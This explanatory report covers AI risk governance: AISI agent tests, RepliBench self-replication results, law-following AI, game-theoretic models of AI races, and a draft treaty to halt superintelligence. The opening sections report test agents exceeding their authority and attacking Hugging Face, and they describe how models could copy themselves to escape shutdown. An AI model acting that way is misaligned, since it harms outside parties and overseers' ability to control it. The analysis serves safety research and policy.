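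According to AISI, the agent kept looking for a way to solve the challenge. Mistakes in some prompts had led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, which gave them a reason to go further, as in the ExploitGym test. But this is only part of the explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the information they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had been unclear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

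The difference between the models is striking, but the runs were not fully independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI also does not know when the agent realised that its actions were affecting the real world, or how far it still believed it was in a simulation. Scientific American notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of its isolated test system. The tests show what these models can do under permissive conditions, but do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

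### Can a system copy itself?

A system that could copy itself to other computers without help would be much harder to shut down. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for this ability. RepliBench divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a copy of the model's weights, starting that copy on another computer, and keeping it running. It contains 20 groups of tasks in controlled environments.

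The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups when it could make ten attempts at each task. On the hardest versions, it reached that level in nine groups. Models still struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. In December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence undetected.

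Success on separate tasks can make the danger look greater than it is, because errors add up over many steps here too. A system with an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each of the four parts would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. But ten independent attempts would give it a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a failed attempt might alert someone, so the number of chances a system gets depends largely on how well people monitor it.

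The testers asked the models to perform these tasks, so the results measure ability, not inclination. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed how an inclination might arise, since an agent might make copies if they helped it complete a task. Barnett rates the release of autonomous AI models as "almost impossible" to reverse. That assessment is most convincing for models that can obtain their own computing power, because if a model still needs a person to pay for its servers, authorities can try to find that person.

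### Building legal limits into the goal

Developers could also use captured intent to make a system safer, by training it to keep obeying limits even when nobody is watching. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors call for "law-following AI", which would serve its users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They want governments to require this in high-stakes settings and to place legal duties directly on AI agents. Current models can read ordinary legal language, so an agent could in principle look up the law, keep up with changes to it and consult a lawyer about difficult cases, whereas older proposals would have translated a few rules into computer code.

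Their main concern is government. A police officer can refuse an unlawful order, and enough refusals can stop an abuse of power. A state staffed by perfectly obedient AI agents would lose this protection. Lawsuits and prosecutions are also weaker against governments than against companies, because officials often have legal immunity and leaders can issue pardons. Agents that refused illegal orders would restore some of this protection, though not against a government that could rewrite the law.

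A critic of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier forum post by O'Keefe, argued that an AI following human preferences would already obey any law that was obviously good. This argument assumes that developers can teach a system those preferences and that its user's wishes are decent. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give further reasons to prefer law: legislatures have a democratic authority that an AI company lacks, statutes are usually more precise than moral principles, and courts can settle disputes about what statutes mean.

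The simple model of resistance suggests two ways to build such a system. A developer could give the law a large weight, but a valuable enough task might still outweigh it. Alternatively, the developer could have the system discard illegal actions before comparing the rest. This is safer in principle, but the legality of many actions is uncertain. An agent that refused any legal risk would be almost useless, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

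Interpreting laws is another difficulty. Suppose a park bans vehicles and an ambulance needs to enter. An agent driving the ambulance would stop at the gate if it followed the law's wording, but enter if it followed the law's purpose. People tolerate some laws, such as speed limits, partly because enforcement is incomplete. Workshop participants worried that millions of strictly obedient agents would enforce rarely used rules far more harshly than legislators intended. An agent working across borders would also need to know which country's law applied.

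Tests so far suggest that agents will not come to follow the law without deliberate effort. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents tend to put completing a task ahead of complying with American copyright law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents harmless requests that they could fulfil by unlawful means, then compares their actions with a checklist based on European Union law. It also tests whether agents comply better when given the relevant legal text and told to obey it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says that simply telling an agent to follow the law helps in some cases.

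The attack on Hugging Face shows why instructions may not be enough. Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their authority but gave this too little weight. The agent that abandoned the email plan did respond to an ethical objection, but it did so during an attack that was itself clearly wrong. Training can evidently produce some restraint, but these agents applied it inconsistently.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks the legal part of the proposal is workable, because legal systems such as Spain's already recognise entities that have duties without being full legal persons. She is more doubtful about the technical part, since an agent might obey the law during tests but stop obeying it when supervision weakens. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends studying agents in real use as well as in tests, and letting independent auditors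 check the companies' results. Even a system that passed every check could lose its restraint if someone obtained its weights and retrained it.

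## Whether a technology nobody can control gives rivals a reason to stop

A state that builds a new weapon first can usually expect to gain from it, because the weapon does what its owner wants. An AI system that resists correction could harm its owner as much as its owner's enemies. Rivals who believe this may each have a selfish reason to stop. Biological weapons are the closest precedent, but the risk that an epidemic would spread back to the attacker's own people did not stop the Soviet Union's secret programme. For AI, whether rivals have a reason to stop depends mainly on how dangerous each side thinks racing is and what it expects the other side to do.

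### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who think nobody can stop an AI race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at the research institute RAND devised in 1950. In the game, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had kept silent.

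An ordinary arms race can have the same structure. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, gives an example in which nuclear weapons cost 1 unit to build and let a country take 2 units from a rival that has none. A country that builds alone gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1, and if neither builds, nothing changes. Each country does better by building, whether its rival holds back (1 instead of 0) or builds (−1 instead of −2). So both build, though both would prefer that neither did.

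In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, and a rabbit if the other won't. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by switching alone. Both prefer the stag, so they only need enough confidence in each other to hunt it. Confidence doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a suspect who is certain the other will stay silent still does better by betraying.

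### A race with two stable outcomes

Carlsmith uses an example to show that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task) could resemble a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other does too. In the example, a country puts the chance of human extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

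He does not put numbers on how much the country values each outcome, so the ones here are invented: 1 for a world order led by the country itself, 0.6 for a mixed order, 0.2 for an order led by its rival and 0 for extinction. The calculation assumes that the country comes first whenever it races.

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country races | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
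| Country holds back | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |

The country should race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back. If the rival sees the situation the same way, a mutual race and mutual restraint are both stable outcomes. The table overstates the value of a mutual race, since both countries cannot come first. If each has an even chance of doing so, the race is worth 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.29 to the country. Its best choices stay the same, but mutual restraint is now worth almost twice as much as a mutual race.

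If the rival holds back, a country does only slightly better by holding back too than by racing. Holding back is worth (1 − r) × 0.6, where r is the risk of extinction under mutual restraint. This falls below 0.50, the value of racing, once r exceeds about 17 per cent, so a pause that brought little progress on safety might not be worth keeping. Racing is also the better choice if the country thinks that racing alone carries a risk below 46 per cent, because racing is then worth more than 0.54, the value of holding back.

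These thresholds depend heavily on how much worse extinction is than defeat. The values above make extinction only slightly worse than living under the rival. If extinction is valued at −1 instead of 0, racing against a restrained rival has an expected value of 0, compared with 0.44 for mutual restraint. Restraint is then the better choice against a restrained rival unless the risk of extinction under mutual restraint exceeds 37.5 per cent.

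How much a country must trust its rival also depends on the value it places on extinction. If it values extinction at 0 and has an even chance of winning a mutual race, it should hold back only if it is at least 84 per cent sure that its rival will too. If it values extinction at −1, it needs to be only 37 per cent sure. Carlsmith points out that expectations can also be self-fulfilling, because a government that insists its rival is bound to race gives that rival a reason to race.

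### How dangerous racing has to be

The LessWrong post gives a more general threshold. Suppose winning the race is worth W, a catastrophe costs D, and the winner has a probability q of losing control. If neither side builds, both get 0. A country whose rival holds back gains by racing only if (1 − q) × W is greater than q × D, which means

q < W ÷ (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk exceeds 10 per cent. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%". He wrote that a country that has stopped cannot retaliate if its rival secretly builds a system and manages to control it. But the cost of losing does not appear in the formula, because it matters only if the rival races. Ash's point is a good reason to demand strong verification, but it does not show that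 a country sure of its rival's restraint would still want to race.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reach a similar result by a different route. In their model one of two countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first country gets A and the second gets B, while acceleration by either costs both countries c. If x is the chance that a country at the normal pace beats one that accelerates, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

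(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, accelerating against a cautious rival brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 60 = 12. A shared loss above 12 makes mutual caution stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. In its model, adding a growing risk of catastrophe could create conditions for cooperation.

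Whether rivals have a reason to stop also depends on whether a second project adds to the danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) considers two players who can each start a project in which AI improves itself. Suppose two projects together cause each player 1.5 units of expected damage. If each project contributes half, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because 0.75 is too little to deter either player. If the first project alone causes the full 1.5, the game is a stag hunt, in which neither player gains by starting a project if the other holds off.

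Carlsmith notes that a large enough extra danger could make restraint the only stable outcome. Suppose that, in his example, a failure in either project would cause extinction and the two could fail independently. With the same values and an even chance of coming first, the country would hold back even against a racing rival if its own project had more than a two-thirds chance of causing extinction.

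### The case against a new Manhattan Project

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a US crash programme to build superintelligence, like the one that produced the atomic bomb. The case for such a programme assumes that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman try to show that if both assumptions are true, the race is too dangerous to enter.

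If an AI project would give the United States a decisive advantage, a nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. Better security could increase this danger, because a rival that could steal the results would have less need to attack, but the theft would also end the American lead. A system powerful enough to defeat any rival's army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. To gain such an advantage, the system would probably have to improve faster than rivals could respond, leaving little time to test ways of controlling it. Even an obedient system could give the few people in charge of it enough power to overturn democracy at home.

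Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They infer that verification could be far from perfect and that enforcement would seldom be necessary. But much of this conclusion depends on the assumption that a state that races alone gets only 2.

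In another of their examples, the United States fears superintelligence but still builds it. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and, if it stops, a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it goes ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

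Katzke and Futerman also think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and that no economy would yet depend on superintelligence. If so, it would fall outside Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for arms control. But inspectors could struggle to tell the projects apart, because companies also use the largest data centres to train their best commercial models. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

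### How bad losing control would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control must be before a state prefers a moratorium. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, are affiliated with his campaign group, the Future of Life Institute.

In the model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a pausing state develops superintelligence more slowly but without that risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. The model also includes the leader's head start and a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. The larger σ is, the less a state gains from extra speed.

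An evenly matched state will join its rival's pause when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1

A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. For evenly matched states, the formulas give these results with three sets of values.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
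| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a range Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a pause easier to reach.

A large lead can make agreement harder, because the trailing state has more to gain from going faster. Suppose the leader would win 80 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. With the values in the first row, the other state will not join a pause until C reaches 3.1, about twice the threshold for evenly matched states. Just below that level, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion". *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised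 AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency. A leader that wants a pause may therefore have to offer its rival something in return.

The model may make pausing look safer than it is, because in it a pause removes all the risk, whereas a pause in Carlsmith's example leaves 10 per cent. The risk of racing is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base their figure of 15 per cent on surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. If the risk were 5 per cent, C would have to reach 2.9 instead of 1.6 for the evenly matched states in the first row.

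Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger of AI is growing. They cite the 2023 letter calling for a pause, signed by over 30,000 people, and a statement in which leading researchers and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The Biden administration then required developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, and several governments founded safety institutes. In a later poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable.

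This is good evidence of growing concern but weaker evidence about what governments would give up. Most of the official steps date from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. A government can also fund a safety institute without slowing AI development. Roussel and colleagues themselves say there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium.

### When rivals disagree about the danger

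A government that does not believe in the danger will race whatever its rival does, and Carlsmith accepts that such a government may not want even a perfectly enforced agreement. If the rival in his example thinks racing carries a 5 per cent risk and mutual restraint a 1 per cent risk, racing alone is worth 0.95 to it and mutual restraint only 0.59.

Whether this sceptical rival would sign an enforceable agreement depends on how likely it thinks it is to win. With even odds, a mutual race is worth 0.57 to it, so it would gain slightly from a deal. If it gives itself a 70 per cent chance, the race is worth 0.72 and it would refuse. Game theorists call it a deadlock when both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Under the scoring in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, mutual safety is the better outcome only if the maximum risk exceeds about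 13 per cent.

Because its sceptical rival will race, the country that fears extinction gets 0.08 from holding back alone and 0.29 from joining the race, so it races too. A race can therefore start even if only one of the two governments is sceptical.

Two governments that are both worried about a technology may still race if each doubts that the other is worried. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise common knowledge, meaning that each side recognises the danger, knows that the other does, and knows that the other knows this. Secret intelligence could convince one government of the danger but would not create common knowledge, so public evidence may be more useful.

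Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the LessWrong post quotes, doubts that agreement about the danger would be enough to make rivals stop. He argues that if governments believed AI was powerful enough to raise safety worries, they would also see that falling months behind could mean permanent defeat. His argument is strongest if controlling the system looks fairly likely, because if control looks unlikely, a more powerful system mainly makes the catastrophe worse.

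### Who would bear the loss

Believing in the danger of AI doesn't always lead people to stop building it. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, yet their companies continue to build more capable systems. This doesn't prove that they are indifferent to the danger, since in a stag hunt it makes sense to race if everyone else will. But a company that succeeds keeps much of the profit, while a catastrophe would harm everyone.

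Extinction would kill the leaders too, but a leader who cares only about personal survival would give no weight to the other eight billion deaths. One reader of the post added that a leader might hope superintelligence would cure ageing. Carlsmith puts the average person's chance of dying at about 0.75 per cent a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, a selfish person would accept another year of delay only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points. An eighty-year-old leader faces a much higher yearly risk of death, so would want a much larger reduction.

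Governments have internal conflicts of interest as well. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face elections every four years, so economic growth before the next vote may matter more to them than a disaster under a successor. Abraham and colleagues add that some countries may be better than others at shifting the risks onto someone else, though this would be harder with extinction than with a smaller disaster.

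### Early profits and false confidence

Before any system escapes control, many weaker ones will make money and help armies while their developers can still switch them off. Abraham and colleagues include these earlier gains in a second version of their model, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country whose rival is cautious does 8 units better by also being cautious if AGI arrives, but earns 2 more by accelerating if it does not. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in that period, caution pays when

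8 × (1 − p) > 2 × p

This requires the chance of arrival to exceed 20 per cent. Countries with these incentives have the least reason to hold back early, when a pause would give researchers the most time. Reciprocity is also weaker here because a country that wins the race may never be punished for cheating.

Progress on safety can also restart a race. Suppose a new control method lowers the risks in Carlsmith's example from 50 and 60 per cent to 40 and 50, and the risk under mutual restraint from 10 per cent to 5. Racing against a restrained rival would then be worth 0.60 and holding back 0.57, so restraint would break down. If both countries race with even odds, the chance of extinction is 45 per cent, even though the method makes every option safer. If the method only appears to work, the chance is 55 per cent. A much larger improvement would make even a race fairly safe, so the danger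 comes from modest improvements and from tests that make a system look safer than it is.

American physicists faced a similar decision during the Second World War, when they considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote one of them, Arthur Compton, as saying it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. The physicists calculated that the danger was negligible and went ahead with the first test in July 1945. They could check their answer against well-understood physics, but nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a superintelligent system.

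## Enforcing a halt on advanced AI

Governments that agreed to stop building more capable AI would need a way to enforce the agreement on one another and on their own companies. Training a model takes researchers, methods, data and compute. Methods and data are information, which spreads easily, and researchers can work almost anywhere. Compute requires physical chips that few factories can make, so most plans for a halt start with them.

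### Why chips are the main control point

A large cluster of AI chips is detectable because it fills a big building and can use as much electricity as a city. Chips are also excludable, meaning a supplier can refuse to sell them, whereas nobody can take back a published method. Finally, chips are countable, and each type performs a known number of operations per second, so an inspector who knows how many a site has can calculate the largest training run it could complete in a month.

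New AI chips come from a few companies. Scher and colleagues reported in 2025 that Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominated the market for the fast memory these chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML made the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own suppliers, which could make chip production harder to control, but new chip-making processes have usually taken decades to mature.

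Chips already sold are harder to control. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside them. If authorities tracked 99 per cent of ten million chips, the other 100,000 could still be enough to train a leading model. Smuggled chips are the hardest to find because they leave few sales records.

### The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues

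Scher and three co-authors, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a complete treaty to prevent the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would form its Executive Council, and a technical body would run inspections and adjust the rules. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft's numbers are best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

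The first step is to limit training compute, measured in arithmetic operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve; only listed techniques allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

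Companies already train models with more computation than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues want a safety margin because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit, and the weights of many were public, so the draft restricts retraining them instead of trying to recall them.

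The second step is to bring chips together where inspectors can watch them. Within 120 days, each country would have to move to a declared site any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

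The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training thresholds. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore easily pass the lower threshold, but passing the upper one would be impractical. Finding larger clusters is the harder problem. Intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. According to the draft's commentary, it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and the search would probably become quite difficult below 100.

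The third step is to monitor what the chips do. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. There they could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the operator's declared work. With current methods, chips must exchange data much faster for training than for inference, so slow cables between them would let a company run models for customers but not train a large one. Inspectors would switch off any chips whose use they could not verify. Monitoring devices built into the chips might eventually replace some inspections, but versions that could resist tampering by a government would probably take two to five years to develop.

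The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by relying on each country's spies and satellites and by offering asylum to whistleblowers. A refusal would look suspicious, though it would not prove a violation.

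### Restricting research and punishing violations

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, after two years 16 chips could do what now takes 144, so the cluster limit would have to fall below two chips to provide the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2.

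The fourth step is therefore to restrict research on more efficient general-purpose training, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, according to an estimate in the draft's commentary. A government would struggle to recruit many of them without anyone noticing. But the commentary acknowledges that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

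Interviews and restrictions on publishing would heavily burden people who had broken no law. The United States has a precedent for such restrictions in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. AI research would be harder to keep secret, because thousands of people already know the field and much of the work has ordinary commercial uses.

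Enforcement, the last step, would begin with trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacking country would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Members could also use these powers against countries that had never joined and so had never promised not to retaliate.

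Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would have substantial drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. Investors would lose money, and the American constitution might require the government to compensate owners whose chips it took. Scher and colleagues think these drawbacks are worth accepting to avoid even a 10 per cent chance of extinction. They concede that the political will does not yet exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

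### Fifteen ways to lose the option

An agreement that would work today might not work in a few years. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, one of Scher's co-authors, describes fifteen developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later. He rates five of them almost impossible to reverse.

| Group | Developments | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | Existing chips become untraceable; new production becomes untraceable; owners defeat monitoring | None |
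| Weaker limits on training | Training spreads across small sites; algorithms improve; new methods need less training compute; limits on research fail | Better algorithms; new methods |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run without people | All three |
| Loss of political support | Society depends on AI; AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states will not punish violations; power shifts between countries | None |

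A model counts as dangerous here if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help build a model that could, or do either after modification. The ratings are judgments, because there are no failed AI treaties to test them against. They also fit the case for acting early that Barnett and his colleagues had already made. But the argument about algorithms and copied models is strong even without the ratings, because nobody can make people forget a published method.

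The developments can reinforce one another. More efficient algorithms make every hidden chip more useful, and hidden chips make it easier to train across many sites. Developers normally keep chips close together during training because the chips constantly exchange data. Newer distributed training methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less. A thousand secret sites with 16 H100s each could in theory reach 10²⁴ operations in under a day, though the distance between sites would slow them down. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the cluster limit or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each response would make enforcement more intrusive, and a skilled government trying to evade the halt might disguise its traffic.

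Barnett recommends measures that would keep a halt possible without starting one. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and restrict exports of chip-making machines. They could also require companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated. These measures would cost much less than a halt, and some could help enforce export controls even if governments never wanted a halt.

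### Why a halt has to come before training

Barnett argues for acting early because training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, while running it takes only a few. Until someone trains a dangerous model, inspectors can concentrate on large clusters. After that, they have to worry about every cluster that could run it, including many below the 16-chip limit.

Deleting a dangerous model would not restore the situation before it was trained, because its developer could not prove that every copy was gone. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves versions along the way. Someone might also recover the weights from electrical signals or other traces that the hardware gives off, and the developer would have the best opportunity. Inspectors could watch a laboratory after it announced the model, but a copy might already be somewhere else.

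Autonomy makes the asymmetry worse. Inspectors can enforce restrictions on human researchers by interviewing them and watching where they work. But if AI systems can do the research, a government could continue with few human experts, using chips that appear to be running an ordinary finished model. Inspectors would then need to find out what the model was working on, which is much harder than detecting a training run. The model could also discover methods that allow the next dangerous model to be trained on a small cluster. Barnett therefore wants a halt before AI can automate research, even if the first system able to do so poses little direct danger.

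If a dangerous system could copy itself to other computers and pay for its own computing power, arresting its owner or closing the original data centre would leave the copies running. Tests have so far found only parts of this ability. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, which include shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions to disable electronics. Such measures would cause enormous harm, and some data centres have shielding that might protect them from the pulses.

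### Why an agreement may weaken over time

Adding chips can undermine a halt even if everyone obeys the rules at first. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the more compute a country has if it decides to cheat, and the less time its rival has to respond.

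The trailing country starts six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower did not, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because copying the leader helps less as the gap closes. Because compute doubles every six months, a follower that began to cheat after a year of mutual restraint would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would catch up in 5.7 months.

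Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, then asks when monitoring would deter cheating at a price both countries would accept. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1. Let w be the number of months available to detect cheating and respond, and let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect it. The chance that a cheat escapes detection is e^(−mw). If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and both countries are back in the race. Cheating does not pay if

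1 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 0.056. The response time, w, must therefore be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that after 18.9 months of the pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
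|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not rely on copying | It cannot start |

Gan chose the values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. He leaves out the security risk of inspections, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. He also assumes that overtaking a paused rival brings a lasting advantage. But in his simulation, a leader that waited for a scheduled restart at month 36 would fall behind a cheating follower and still reach the most advanced level first.

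The example also leaves a lot of risk. The cheapest monitoring that would deter a calculating government from cheating would detect cheating in time in only 32 per cent of cases, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. If one success could cause a catastrophe, the other country would want much better monitoring and would have to pay more for it.

Very high stakes can weaken the agreement in another way. When Gan replaces the example's risks with those from his main simulation, an early race looks so dangerous that the leader would rather fall behind than restart. Its threat to respond to cheating is then not credible, so a follower can cheat without fear. Safety research during the pause gradually makes restarting less dangerous, but with these risks the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

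The basic mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it implies that the response time in the model would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. Scher's draft would allow the Executive Council to limit annual chip production, and Gan's result suggests that this power might be essential to a long halt. Limiting production would also make the halt more burdensome, because people would have fewer chips for running the models they were still allowed to use.

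### Leaving an agreement, and ending one

A halt meant to last until AI is safe needs a way to decide when it is safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None contains specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover what happens if one country wants to leave.

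A test for relaxing limits on AI should measure the real danger and give a clear answer, but these aims conflict. A fixed date is clear but doesn't measure safety. A panel of experts could judge safety more directly, but governments might disagree with the panel or think it too cautious. Companies would also have a financial reason to satisfy the wording of any test without making their systems safe. If a halt had a known end date, they could spend its last months preparing to resume development as fast as possible.

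Finke recommends a halt of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. This postpones the hardest decision, but it might let governments agree to a halt before they agree on what counts as safe. Scher and colleagues suggest more demanding conditions, including strong controls on misuse and a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They think a halt might need to last for decades.

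They also disagree about how much notice a departing country should give. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest-built leading data centre so far took about that long to build. He worries that a country outside the agreement could catch up while members are still bound by it. Scher's draft requires 12 months' notice, and a departing country would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines. That rule addresses the danger that a member will leave in order to race.

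A long notice period helps only if the departing government respects it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions did not reverse its programme. Scher and colleagues mention off switches, which could make leaving harder by letting the United States and China disable each other's clusters. Such switches would be a stronger guarantee than a promise, but each country would also give its main rival the power to shut down AI services that its own businesses or armed forces relied on.

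### Deterrence by sabotage

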